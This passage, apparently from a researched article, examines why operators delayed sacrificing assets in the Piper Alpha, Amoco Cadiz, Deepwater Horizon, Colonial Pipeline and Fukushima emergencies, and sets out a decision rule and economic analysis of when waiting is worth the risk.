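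An electric fire pump's motor still has a circuit breaker for short circuits, which could start another fire. NFPA 20, the American standard for fire pumps, also requires the breaker to disconnect a jammed motor, which pumps no water and draws roughly six times its normal current, within 8 to 20 seconds. When a diesel fire pump is responding to a fire, the standard calls for an alarm if oil pressure is low or the engine is too hot, but for a shutdown if the engine overspeeds.

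## Accidents at sea and on oil platforms

When Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, caught fire on the night of 6 July 1988, the managers of two neighbouring platforms could have weakened the fire by giving up some of their own oil production. One began to do so about 40 minutes after the first explosion, and the other after about an hour. Piper Alpha's own fire pumps could start automatically, but its crew usually kept them on manual because the pumps could suck in divers working near the intakes. During the fire, smoke and flames stopped anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. The crew had accepted a higher risk from fire to protect the divers, not the equipment.

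People have blamed money for that delay, and for delays before the tanker Amoco Cadiz was wrecked in 1978 and during the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

### Piper Alpha's neighbours

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha and a nearby platform, Claymore, and Texaco operated a third, Tartan. Tartan sent its oil to Claymore, and the combined flow joined Piper Alpha's oil at a Y-shaped junction on the way to a terminal in Orkney. Separate high-pressure lines carried gas between Piper Alpha and the other two platforms, and on to MCP-01, a compression platform that Total ran.

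At about 22:00, leaking condensate, a light liquid separated from natural gas, exploded on Piper Alpha and broke an oil pipe. Almost at once, a control-room operator pressed the emergency stop, which halted the platform's production by shutting its wells and also closed valves on its pipelines.

The valve on Piper Alpha's oil export line does not seem to have closed tightly, according to *Piper Alpha*, a review of the accident by Macleod and Richardson (2018) based on the public inquiry. The Tartan and Claymore platforms were still pumping oil into the shared line, and some of it flowed backwards through the leaking valve and out of the broken pipe. The oil flooded the floor, ran down to the level below and burned against the gas lines.

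| Time | On Piper Alpha | On Tartan and Claymore |
|---|---|---|
| About 22:00 | First explosion, then an oil fire | Both producing |
| About 22:20 | Gas line from Tartan bursts | Managers have just learned of the fire; both producing |
| About 22:40 | | Tartan starts to shut down oil |
| About 22:50 | Gas line to MCP-01 bursts | |
| About 23:00 | | Claymore starts to shut down oil |
| About 23:20 | Gas line to Claymore bursts | |

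By stopping production, Occidental and Texaco would have lost some output, most of which they could have pumped later. That loss would have been small compared with a ruined reactor, and tiny compared with the loss of Piper Alpha, where 167 people died, including two rescuers. Macleod and Richardson put the financial loss at about £2 billion.

The managers of Tartan and Claymore decided to keep producing and wait for orders from Aberdeen. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that the crews did not feel they had the authority to stop without an instruction from shore. Macleod and Richardson blame the loss of communications, since the first explosion cut Piper Alpha off and nobody on it could tell the other platforms to stop. Teaching material from Road Safety Education Victoria, which is a weak source for a claim about motive, instead blames company pressure to maintain production.

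These explanations overlap. A manager who needs permission to stop production, but not to continue it, will tend to continue if he cannot reach anyone by telephone. He may not be thinking about money, although the company may expect him to ask because it is concerned about money. By stopping, Tartan's manager would also have given up Texaco's oil to help Occidental's platform.

It is less clear that a quicker decision would have saved Piper Alpha. The gas could not have been removed in time. Sylvester-Evans (1990) lists about 450 tonnes of gas in the line from Tartan, 260 tonnes in the line to Claymore and 1,280 tonnes in the line to MCP-01. Macleod and Richardson conclude that the other platforms could not have burned off enough gas to make a real difference. They think stopping the flow of oil would probably have helped, because the oil fire heated the gas lines until they burst.

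But they also consider Piper Alpha doomed once the first gas line had burst, which happened only 20 minutes after the explosion. The managers had learned of the fire shortly before, so even if they had stopped the oil immediately, they would have had at most a few minutes to save the platform. Their later hesitation fed the fire and may have made escape harder, but it did not cause the loss of the platform. To stop the oil in time, they would have needed either a working link to Piper Alpha or a rule to shut down whenever they lost contact with it.

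Before the accident, Occidental had passed up a better chance to limit such a fire. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recalled in a speech for the thirtieth anniversary that consultants warned the company in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight and that the gas lines would take hours to empty. Management rejected valves on the seabed, which could have cut off the gas below the platform, as impractical. Cost may have influenced that judgement, but Cullen criticised the managers for relying on their opinion that the fire would not happen, without systematically assessing the hazard.

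### The Amoco Cadiz and the salvage contract

On the morning of 16 March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz was carrying about 220,000 tons of crude oil from the Persian Gulf to the Netherlands. Its steering gear failed at about 09:45 in heavy seas north of Ushant, an island off Brittany. At about 10:20 the captain, Pasquale Bardari, warned other ships that he could not manoeuvre. His engineers tried to repair the steering, and he did not ask for a tug until about 11:20.

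A German salvage tug, the Pacific, was nearby, and its captain, Hartmut Weinert, offered help within minutes under Lloyd's Open Form, a standard "no cure, no pay" contract. The salvor is paid only if the rescue succeeds, and arbitrators in London then set the reward, taking into account the value of the ship and cargo saved. For a fully loaded supertanker, the reward could be very large. Bardari wanted an ordinary tow at an agreed price and declined.

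Amoco stood to give up a share of the value of its ship and cargo in return for a better chance of keeping the rest. A ship's captain can normally accept salvage terms in an emergency, but Bardari consulted the company's office in Chicago. Settling the terms took about four hours.

The tug did not wait for a signature, so the dispute is less clearly a case of an owner haggling while a disaster approached than it seems. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Amoco Transport Co. v. Bugsier Reederei & Bergungs A.G*, a report on later litigation, the Pacific's crew prepared a towline and attached it to the tanker even though Bardari had refused the contract. The tug had arrived at about 12:20, and the line was in place at around 14:00.

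The line broke at about 16:15. By then the parties had agreed, or very nearly agreed, on terms. The tug's crew spent the next few hours trying to attach another line in worsening weather, and Bardari dropped an anchor, which did not hold. A second line was in place shortly before 21:00, but the tanker was too heavy and too close to the shore. It struck the rocks a few minutes after 21:00 and later broke apart and lost its whole cargo.

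| Period on 16 March | Length | What was happening | Could money have caused delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 09:45 to 11:20 | 1 h 35 min | Engineers tried to repair the steering; no request for a tug | Possibly |
| About 11:20 to 14:00 | 2 h 40 min | The tug travelled to the tanker and attached a line; the captains disagreed about terms | Little sign of it |
| About 14:00 to 16:15 | 2 h 15 min | The tug towed; Amoco considered the terms | Only if the tug held back |
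| About 16:15 to 21:00 | 4 h 45 min | The line had broken; the tug's crew tried to attach another | No |

Amoco later claimed that the tug's owner, Bugsier, had been negligent before the contract was signed, and in 1981 a US appeals court ruled that arbitrators in London should hear the claim. The tug, the Pacific, was already pulling before the signing, and under "no cure, no pay" its owner had a strong interest in saving the tanker. Still, a salvor might well have put less effort into the tow while nobody had promised to pay on its terms.

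French claimants sued Amoco in Chicago, where Judge Frank McGarr found that the operating company, Amoco International Oil, had negligently failed to keep the ship, and its steering gear in particular, seaworthy and adequately maintained. The gear had complied with the international rules of the time, but it relied on a single hydraulic circuit, so one failure could disable it. On that finding, the decisive fault came before the voyage, and the argument over salvage terms was minor by comparison.

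The hour and a half before Bardari asked for a tug is harder to excuse, because nobody was towing the ship. He may have wanted to spare Amoco the expense, or he may equally have believed that the engineers would succeed. According to EBSCO's summary of the accident, a British marine safety expert, Lesley Maynard, assisted him during the crisis. If the tug had arrived an hour and a half sooner, its crew would have had that much longer to replace the broken line. They spent more than four hours trying without success, though, so the extra time might not have been enough.

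The contract also affected what the salvor had reason to protect. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, point out that salvors traditionally counted a job as a success if they saved property. Under a simple "no cure, no pay" contract, a crew that kept oil off the coast but lost the ship could go unpaid. This incentive made no difference on the Amoco Cadiz, because saving the ship was also the best way to protect the coast.

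### Two decisions on the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig owned by Transocean, was drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 its crew was preparing to seal the well and leave. They tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the well and watching for leaks into it. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, which Cullen, in the same speech, calls a clear sign that the test had failed. The crew explained the reading away because they had assumed from the start that the cement was sound.

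That evening oil and gas entered the well and rose towards the rig. Drilling mud, the heavy fluid that normally holds the oil and gas down, spilled onto the rig floor at about 21:40. The first explosion came at about 21:49. Eleven people died, and the well leaked into the Gulf for almost three months.

In the nine minutes before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, the drill crew had to decide where to send the flow from the well. A wide pipe called the riser connected the rig to the well on the seabed. At the top of the riser was a diverter, which could close around the drill pipe and send the flow either to a mud-gas separator or through pipes over the side of the rig. The separator is a tank that lets gas escape so that the crew can reuse the mud. It works well for small amounts of gas, but the crew used it for a blowout, which overwhelmed it, and gas spread over the deck. BP's *Deepwater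 Horizon Accident Investigation Report* includes a model of how the gas cloud grew over the first four minutes.

Sending the flow overboard would have meant losing the mud and polluting the sea. A company pays for its mud and may be held responsible for the pollution, so a crew has some reason to prefer the separator. That reason makes sense only if the flow is small. Nobody who understood that the rig was about to explode would have risked the rig and everyone on it to save some mud, so if the crew did want to save the mud, they must first have misjudged the danger.

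The equipment also made the wrong choice easier. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a US agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that the diverter was used both routinely and in emergencies, and that sending the flow overboard took several steps. A crew in a hurry would naturally use the everyday route. The men on the rig floor died in the explosion, so investigators could not ask them why they chose the separator.

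The other decision was whether to disconnect from the well. The rig's emergency disconnect system was designed to cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the riser so the rig could move away. Using it would have meant losing pipe and mud, and perhaps spending weeks reconnecting. The subsea supervisor pressed the button at about 21:56, seven minutes after the first explosion, but the rig did not come free. He later testified that when he said he was going to disconnect, the captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting.

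In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Judge Carl Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held the captain responsible for not disconnecting in time. Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, reports that he failed to act because he was confused about who was in charge. His reply alone might suggest instead that he wanted to spare the well. Transocean had divided command of the rig. An installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, but the captain took over in an emergency. Who had the authority to disconnect therefore depended on whether the emergency had begun.

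Concern for assets would have been a reason both for and against disconnecting. Disconnecting would have delayed BP's work on its well, but it was the best hope of saving Transocean's rig, which was worth far more than the pipe and mud. The captain worked for Transocean, so if he had cared only about his employer's property, he should have disconnected early.

An earlier attempt to disconnect might also have failed. According to Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part III*, Barbier found Transocean negligent for failing to maintain the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that the disconnect system relied on. He also faulted the company for not sending the flow overboard and for its late attempt to disconnect. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, the contractor that had cemented the well.

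There is better evidence that money influenced decisions before the emergency. The court found that BP was under financial pressure to finish the well quickly, which may have made people more willing to accept a doubtful test result. But by the time mud was pouring onto the rig floor, finishing quickly was no longer possible.

### Why Colonial Pipeline could stop

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel to the eastern United States through about 5,500 miles (8,900 km) of pipe. Just before 05:00 on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note from hackers on an office computer. The employee told the operations supervisor at the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline shut down.

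Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress that the shutdown was meant to keep the malware from reaching the separate network that controls the pipeline, if it had not already. Staff began the shutdown at about 05:55 and had confirmed by 06:10 that every line had stopped. The supervisor accepted a large, certain loss without knowing whether the control network was in danger.

The loss fell mostly on other people. The pipeline stayed shut for six days, and drivers in the Southeast panic-bought fuel until many petrol stations ran out, according to KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*. Blount told senators that stopping was "absolutely the right decision" and that his employees had done what they were trained to do. He was defending his company, and nobody can say whether the attack would have spread if the fuel had kept flowing, so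 his account of who gave the order is more useful than his opinion of it.

Several things made the order to stop the pipeline easier to give. A supervisor in the control room could give it alone, and he had been trained in what to do. A ransom note is also much harder to explain away than an odd pressure reading. Finally, stopping did not damage the pipes, so the company could expect to use the pipeline again.

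The ability to restart after a shutdown cannot be the whole explanation, because Tartan and Claymore had it too. Their managers differed from Colonial's supervisor mainly in what they knew and in whether they thought the decision was theirs. They would also have been shutting down to help another platform, while he was protecting his own company's system.

Restarting the pipeline was harder than shutting it down. Colonial ran some sections by hand, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. Executives decided it would be quicker to pay the criminals. Fortune (2021) reported that the company paid $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department later recovered.

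Colonial did not shut down especially fast. It finished about 70 minutes after discovering the note, while Claymore began to shut down its oil an hour after the first explosion on Piper Alpha. Seventy minutes was apparently soon enough for a computer attack that had not reached the controls, but it would have been far too slow for the Piper Alpha oil fire, which burst a gas line in 20 minutes.

### Money, authority and misjudged danger

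The table gives the explanation that the evidence best supports for each decision.

| Decision | What it would have cost | Who could make it | Time taken | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop oil from Tartan and Claymore | Output until restart | Each platform's manager, though both looked to shore | About 40 and 60 minutes after the explosion | Unclear authority and lost communications |
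| Call a tug for the Amoco Cadiz | A towing or salvage fee | The captain | About 95 minutes | Hope of a repair; money possible |
| Accept the salvage terms | A share of the value of ship and cargo | The captain, who consulted Chicago | About 4 hours | Money, though the tug worked meanwhile |
| Send the Macondo flow overboard | Drilling mud, and pollution of the sea | The drill crew | Not done in the 9 minutes available | Misjudged danger and awkward equipment |
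| Disconnect the Deepwater Horizon | Pipe, mud and time on the well | The captain or the installation manager | About 7 minutes after the explosion | Unclear authority |
| Stop Colonial's pipeline | Fuel deliveries for six days | The control-centre supervisor | About 70 minutes | Clear authority and training |

Of these cases, only the argument over salvage terms clearly shows someone trying to limit a financial loss during the emergency, and it seems to have caused little or no delay. Similarly, in the dispute over Unit 2 at Fukushima, an official openly wanted to spare the reactor, but the crews' work does not seem to have slowed. On Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon, people who could have acted were unsure whether they were allowed to, which is why later reforms gave one person the power to act.

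Concern for assets can still affect such cases indirectly. A company that wants steady production may require staff to get permission before stopping it, or put off buying a valve it thinks it will never use. During an accident, the people in charge may follow the rule or use the equipment they have without thinking about the financial reasons behind either. Investigators can find that a valve was missing more easily than they can establish why the company did not buy it.

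### Why accident cases are a biased sample

These cases cannot show how often people hesitate to sacrifice valuable assets, because inquiries mostly study emergencies that ended badly. If a captain calls a tug at once and it holds the ship, there is no wreck to investigate and probably no trial. Colonial's shutdown is well documented because it emptied petrol stations and brought its chief executive before Congress. If a supervisor had stopped a smaller pipeline for an hour, there would be little record of it beyond a log entry.

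An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that crews face 1,000 emergencies, act promptly in 900 and delay in 100, and that disaster follows in 1% of the prompt cases and 20% of the delayed ones. That makes 9 disasters after prompt action and 20 after delay. Someone who read all 29 inquiries would find delay in 69% of them and might conclude that crews usually hesitate, although they acted promptly in 90% of the emergencies.

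Readers cannot tell from the inquiries alone how dangerous delay is, because they also need to know how many crews delayed and avoided disaster. If crews delayed in 100 of 1,000 emergencies, and 5% of emergencies ended in disaster whether or not the crew delayed, then 5 of the 50 disasters would have followed a delay. An inquiry into one of those 5 might still blame the delay, because it preceded the disaster and looks bad in hindsight.

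Cullen was struck by how often warning signs had come before major accidents, and he drew the examples in his speech from accident reports. The reports are good evidence that people missed those signs, but they do not show how many similar signs came to nothing. A manager therefore cannot use them to estimate how often a warning like the one in front of him leads to disaster.

The record also leaves out most unnecessary sacrifices. A company that shuts down a sound platform because of a faulty alarm loses money, but a public inquiry is unlikely to follow. Anyone who learns only from disasters will therefore see the harm caused by waiting much more clearly than the losses caused by acting too soon.

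## When waiting is worth the risk

Waiting is sometimes the right decision. A crew that waits may restore power or find that the alarm was false, and so keep an asset that a more cautious crew would have destroyed. Inquiries rarely look at such cases, so their verdicts are a poor guide to when a crew should wait, and a simple calculation is a better one.

### The waiting rule

Suppose a crew can either sacrifice an asset worth A now, which is certain to stop the emergency, or wait one period, say an hour, and then decide. L is the further harm a disaster would do, on top of the loss of the asset. The wait can end in three ways.

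| What happens during the wait | Chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A gentler remedy works | r | 0 |
| The disaster becomes unavoidable | h | A + L |
| Neither, so the crew makes the sacrifice after all | 1 − r − h | A |

The average loss from waiting, found by multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results, is A + hL − rA. Acting now loses the asset's value, A. Waiting therefore has a lower average loss only if rA, the chance of saving the asset times its value, is greater than hL, the chance of disaster times the further harm.

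If the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as losing the asset (L = 100A), waiting is worth the risk only when the repair is more than 100 times as likely as the disaster. A crew with a 30% chance of fixing the problem in the next hour should therefore wait only if the chance of disaster in that hour is below 0.3%. At a steady 0.3% an hour, a disaster would take two weeks on average, so the crew should not wait unless the plant could be expected to run for about two weeks without one.

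In these terms, Omoto's defence of TEPCO can hold only for a reactor whose fuel was still intact. Once the fuel had melted, A was close to zero, so there was almost nothing to gain by waiting.

### What economists say about irreversible choices

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, starting with land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide on a development that it can't undo when it doesn't know what the land will be worth. Suppose that developing a valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 more or 10 less than preserving it. The expected gain from committing to develop it today is zero. Someone who can wait to find out will develop the valley only if it is worth more, and so can expect a gain of 5, which is the option value of waiting.

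Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later found the same kind of value in business investment. A firm that builds a factory before it knows the future price of its product gives up the chance to stay out if the price falls. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two models are mathematically equivalent. In both, the option to wait has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The same is true of the waiting rule. If r is zero, any risk of disaster makes waiting a mistake.

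In an emergency, however, the disaster is irreversible too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case with both kinds of irreversibility. A society can spend $2 billion now to stop a pollutant, or wait ten years to find out how harmful it is. Money spent now can't be recovered if the pollutant proves fairly harmless, while pollution that builds up during the wait will take decades to clear. With his starting numbers, waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant clears half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million.

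Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty about the harm, with the average unchanged, strengthens the case for waiting. This finding is hard to apply to a reactor accident. In his model, society learns how serious the harm is after ten years, when it can still act. The crew at Unit 1 had a gauge that was probably misleading them, and another hour of watching it might only have made them more confident in a false reading. Waiting for more information makes sense only if someone can say where it will come from and there will still be time to act on it.

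### When the operator pays only part of the loss

The discussion so far has assumed that one party bears both losses. In practice, a plant's owner loses the whole asset if staff sacrifice it, but much of the harm from a disaster falls on other people.

Suppose the operator would bear only a tenth of L. In the example, its own loss in a disaster falls from 100A to 10A, and waiting reduces its average loss as long as h is below 3% an hour. When h is between 0.3% and 3%, the operator gains by waiting but the public loses. At 1%, waiting reduces the operator's average loss from A to 0.8A but raises the average total loss from A to 1.7A. A manager who waited at that rate could have calculated the company's interests honestly and correctly.

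The law can try to close this gap by making the operator pay for all the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this limit affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because either takes everything. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm.

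In his model, an injurer chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, a sufficiently poor injurer takes no care, and above that level of wealth, care increases with assets. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because an injurer that takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only reduces the chance of having to pay.

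Shavell was writing about precautions before an accident, but his argument also applies to waiting during one. A company worth 11A in total, including the asset, can lose at most 10A more after losing the asset, however bad the disaster is. The gap between the company's threshold and the public's is therefore widest for the worst disasters. If L rises from 100A to 1,000A, the public's threshold falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, but the company's stays at 3%.

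Compulsory insurance is one remedy he considers. It works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If not, it can make matters worse, because the company no longer has even its own assets at stake. An insurer can check whether a plant owns a portable compressor, but would find it much harder to predict how long the managers would hesitate before ruining a reactor. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring companies to hold enough assets or insurance can keep some out of a business they ought to be in.

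### What Fukushima cost and who is paying

In 2013 Japan's industry ministry put the cost of dealing with the Fukushima accident at 11 trillion yen, and in 2016 it nearly doubled the estimate to 21.5 trillion, according to Asia Times. The commonly quoted 22 trillion yen comes from the 2016 estimate. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the estimate had reached 23.4 trillion by the end of 2023, including 8 trillion for decommissioning the damaged reactors. The government's estimate two years after the accident was only about half of its later ones, so Yoshida could hardly have known L while the accident was happening.

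Divided equally among the three reactors that melted, 23.4 trillion yen comes to 7.8 trillion each. The ratio of 100 in the example would then fit a reactor worth 78 billion yen. For a reactor worth 780 billion yen, the ratio would be 10 and the public's threshold 3%. These comparisons are rough. The crews did use seawater, so the bill covers the disaster that happened anyway, not the harm they prevented by continuing to cool the reactors, which could have been much greater. On the other hand, the owner would have had to decommission the reactors some day even without an accident.

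Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage, passed in 1961, makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without limit, whether or not it was at fault. In principle this gives the operator the same threshold as the public, at least for harm that the law compensates. A government committee set up under the Act issues guidelines on who should receive compensation, and it published the first full set for the Fukushima accident in August 2011, according to the Reconstruction Agency. The state has no such liability, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that it was not liable for the accident, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

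But the Act required TEPCO to have only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security for the plant, about half a percent of the eventual bill. Although its liability was unlimited, TEPCO could not pay the rest when it fell due, so the government created a fund to advance the money and recover it later. Japan's Board of Audit reviewed the arrangement in November 2026 and found that the government would recover the money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stayed where it was (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026).

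By March 2026 TEPCO had paid about 11.7 trillion yen in compensation, including the cost of decontaminating land, and almost all of it came from the state. The state has set aside 15.4 trillion yen in bonds to fund these payments. It expects to recover the money from yearly contributions by TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators, from selling its TEPCO shares, and partly from public money for storing contaminated soil.

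| The Board of Audit's assumptions | Recovery complete (fiscal year) | TEPCO's own contributions (trillion yen) | Share of the 15.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions and share sales both meet their targets | 2050 | 5.1 | 33% |
| TEPCO's extra contribution stays at its 2025 level | 2054 | 4.5 | 29% |
| The share price stays at its 2025 level | 2059 | 6.6 | 43% |
| Both stay at their 2025 levels | 2065 | 5.6 | 37% |

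TEPCO's extra contribution depends on its profits. The fund requested nothing for fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices pushed the company into a loss, and 230 billion yen for the next year. The state also pays the interest on the money it borrows. At March 2026 rates, that would be about 100 billion yen a year.

TEPCO also has to fund the decommissioning. If that costs the full 8 trillion yen, the company will pay 54% to 62% of the 23.4 trillion, far more than a tenth, though spread over decades and partly at its customers' expense. A company that expected to pay 54% would have a threshold of about 0.6% in the example, not far from the public's 0.3%. TEPCO's managers could not have expected this arrangement in March 2011, because the government devised it afterwards. But they could have foreseen that a large enough accident would ruin the company, and beyond that point Shavell's argument applies.

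The gap between private and public losses is therefore a reason to distrust an operator's judgement about when to wait, but it doesn't prove that this gap led TEPCO to wait. For that, TEPCO's managers would have had to expect the state or the victims to bear much of the loss, and no one has produced evidence that they were thinking about this during the emergency.

### When the sacrifice might not work

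The basic rule assumes that the sacrifice always works. At Fukushima it did not, because by TEPCO's estimate only about a third of the first seawater pumped towards Unit 1 reached the reactor vessel.

Suppose the sacrifice prevents the disaster with probability s, and making it rules out the gentler remedy. The expected loss from acting now is then A + (1 − s)L. A successful repair saves the asset and also removes the risk that the sacrifice would have failed. Waiting therefore has the lower expected loss if r[A + (1 − s)L] is greater than hsL.

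With s = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.3% to about 31%. This increase depends heavily on the assumption that the crew can't continue the repair after making the sacrifice. If they can, waiting is worth the risk only if rA is greater than hsL, and the threshold is 0.6%.

| Chance that the sacrifice works | Public threshold if it rules out the repair | Operator's threshold, bearing a tenth of L, if it rules out the repair | Public threshold if the repair can continue |
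|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 6.7% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 31% | 36% | 0.6% |

The crew at Unit 2 on 13 March faced something close to an either-or choice, because injecting seawater meant giving up the steam-driven pump. Operators who doubted that the fire engines could replace the pump had a good reason to keep it running, unrelated to the reactor's price. At Unit 1, electricians could still try to restore power during seawater injection, so doubts about the seawater were a much weaker reason to hold it back.

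The table also shows that the interests of the operator and the public converge as the sacrifice becomes less reliable. When the sacrifice has a 50% chance of working, the operator's threshold is 31% and the public's is 36%. Both mainly want to avoid the disaster, and both stand to lose more by abandoning a good repair than by losing the asset. An operator's reluctance is most likely to reflect its own finances when the sacrifice is almost sure to work.

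### Why it pays to prepare early

Preparing to sacrifice an asset usually costs much less than sacrificing it. A crew can lay a hose, charge a battery or test a valve without damaging the reactor, and can put the hose away if the power comes back.

Suppose the chance of disaster is now 0.1% an hour. With L = 100A and r = 0.3, the crew should wait. Suppose also that the sacrifice takes an hour to prepare, and that the risk has a 10% chance of jumping to 5% an hour once the first hour is over. If it jumps, a crew that has prepared can act at once and lose A, but an unprepared crew has to spend another hour at the higher risk, which raises its average loss by 4.7A. The chance that the first hour brings neither a repair nor a disaster is about 70%, so preparing during that hour reduces the average loss by 0.7 × 0.1 × 4.7A, or about a third of the asset's value.

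A crew that would be wrong to sacrifice the reactor now could therefore be right to spend up to a third of its value preparing to do so. Hoses and batteries cost far less than that. Preparation mainly takes people's time, which was scarce on the morning of 12 March, when Yoshida's staff were trying to vent Unit 1. Preparing before an accident does not take staff away from such urgent work.

### The preference for a gamble

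Even a manager who would bear the whole loss might wait too long, because people tend to dislike sure losses. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

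A manager deciding whether to sacrifice an asset faces a choice like the first one, between accepting a definite loss now and taking a chance on losing nothing. The people in the experiment had spent nothing, so this differs from the sunk cost effect, which makes people hold on to something because of what they have already spent on it.

The experiment applies less well when the disaster is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) say that people commonly prefer to gamble when the alternative to a sure loss is "a substantial probability of a larger loss". But in the 1979 study, 83% of people chose a certain loss of 5 over a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. A manager who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand may therefore be too willing to give up the asset, and may start to gamble only as the danger grows, when waiting is most harmful.

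Participants also made hypothetical choices about their own money, whereas a plant manager could lose his employer's reactor and perhaps his own life. The results make it plausible that people delay sacrifices for psychological reasons, but can't show how often this happens in control rooms.

Travadel doubts that this kind of analysis describes what people do in an accident. He cites research finding that firefighters and others who work under pressure don't see themselves as comparing options or estimating probabilities. They act on experience and adjust as they go. Yoshida told investigators that he had given his orders in total confusion and in no logical order. The waiting rule is therefore more useful for writing procedures before an accident or judging decisions afterwards than for guiding a superintendent during one.

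### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats r and h as known and constant. If they were constant, a crew that was right to wait for the first hour would be right to keep waiting until the repair or the disaster came. But in most emergencies the danger grows as batteries run down and tanks empty, so waiting can stop being the right choice. Some models allow for this. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, studies when to adopt an environmental policy if delay might push nature past a tipping point.

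Looking only one hour ahead can also mislead a crew. If a power cable will arrive in four hours and has a 90% chance of working, the chance of repair in the next hour is zero, so under the rule the crew should act now. But over the full four hours, waiting is the better choice if the total chance of disaster is below 0.9%, or a little over 0.2% an hour. A crew should therefore compare acting now with the whole expected wait. It should also doubt the estimate if the cable's arrival keeps being delayed.

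Nobody can measure h during an accident. If a crew thinks h is between 0.1% and 5%, the rule gives opposite answers at the two ends. Some decision theorists would have the crew plan for the worst plausible case, which here means acting. That is easier to justify when L is enormous, but a crew that always assumed the worst would destroy many sound machines.

False alarms have the same effect. If waiting an hour will reveal that an alarm is false, r already includes that possibility. If the crew won't find out in time, they also have to consider how often such alarms are real. Suppose one in 200 alarms is real and the crew makes the sacrifice every time. They will give up assets worth 200A to prevent one disaster costing about 100A. In that case, improving the sensor might help more than deciding faster.

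The operator may also bear only part of the harm from the sacrifice. Drivers bore much of the harm from Colonial Pipeline's shutdown, and a company in that position may act too soon from the public's point of view. The same is true of venting, which exposes the neighbours to radioactive material.

Finally, the rule counts only money, but disasters also kill people. Including deaths in L usually lowers the threshold, but some sacrifices also lead to deaths. More than 160,000 people in Fukushima Prefecture had to leave their homes, according to Kainuma, in *Disaster Recovery Frontier*. By April 2020 the prefecture had counted 2,306 deaths from illness linked to the disaster and the long evacuation, more than the 1,605 people killed there directly by the earthquake and tsunami. Some of the 2,306 may have been fleeing the tsunami rather than the reactors. Still, an official who evacuates a hospital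 so that a plant can vent sooner puts the patients at risk, and that risk belongs in A.

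## Ways of settling the sacrifice in advance

A superintendent cannot work out the waiting rule during an accident, but a company or a government can settle much of the matter years earlier. It can give authority to sacrifice the asset to the person closest to the danger, or to an outsider with no stake in the asset. It can set a limit, such as a pressure, at which people must act. It can also spread the loss among everyone who gains from the sacrifice, so that no single owner has much reason to resist.

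### Authority for the person closest to the danger

Japan's new regulator addressed the dispute over seawater in its rules. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *実用発電用原子炉に係る発電用原子炉設置者の重大事故の発生及び拡大の防止に必要な措置を実施するために必要な技術的能力に係る審査基準* (2013) sets out what an operator must show before the regulator accepts that it can handle a severe accident. The operator must settle in advance the criteria for using seawater and for venting, and its procedures must tie emergency actions to measurable conditions such as water level and pressure. It must also show that it puts safety ahead of protecting property, including equipment. The Authority's *Outline of New Regulatory Requirements For Light Water Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), from two months earlier, has no such clause in its list of requirements for procedures.

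Several other requirements match particular failures at Fukushima Daiichi. An operator must keep hoses and pumps ready, be able to draw water from the sea, and be able to switch water sources without interrupting the supply. Workers must be able to open the vent's valves by hand, protected from radiation, even after severe core damage. The emergency organisation must be able to cope with accidents at every reactor on the site at once.

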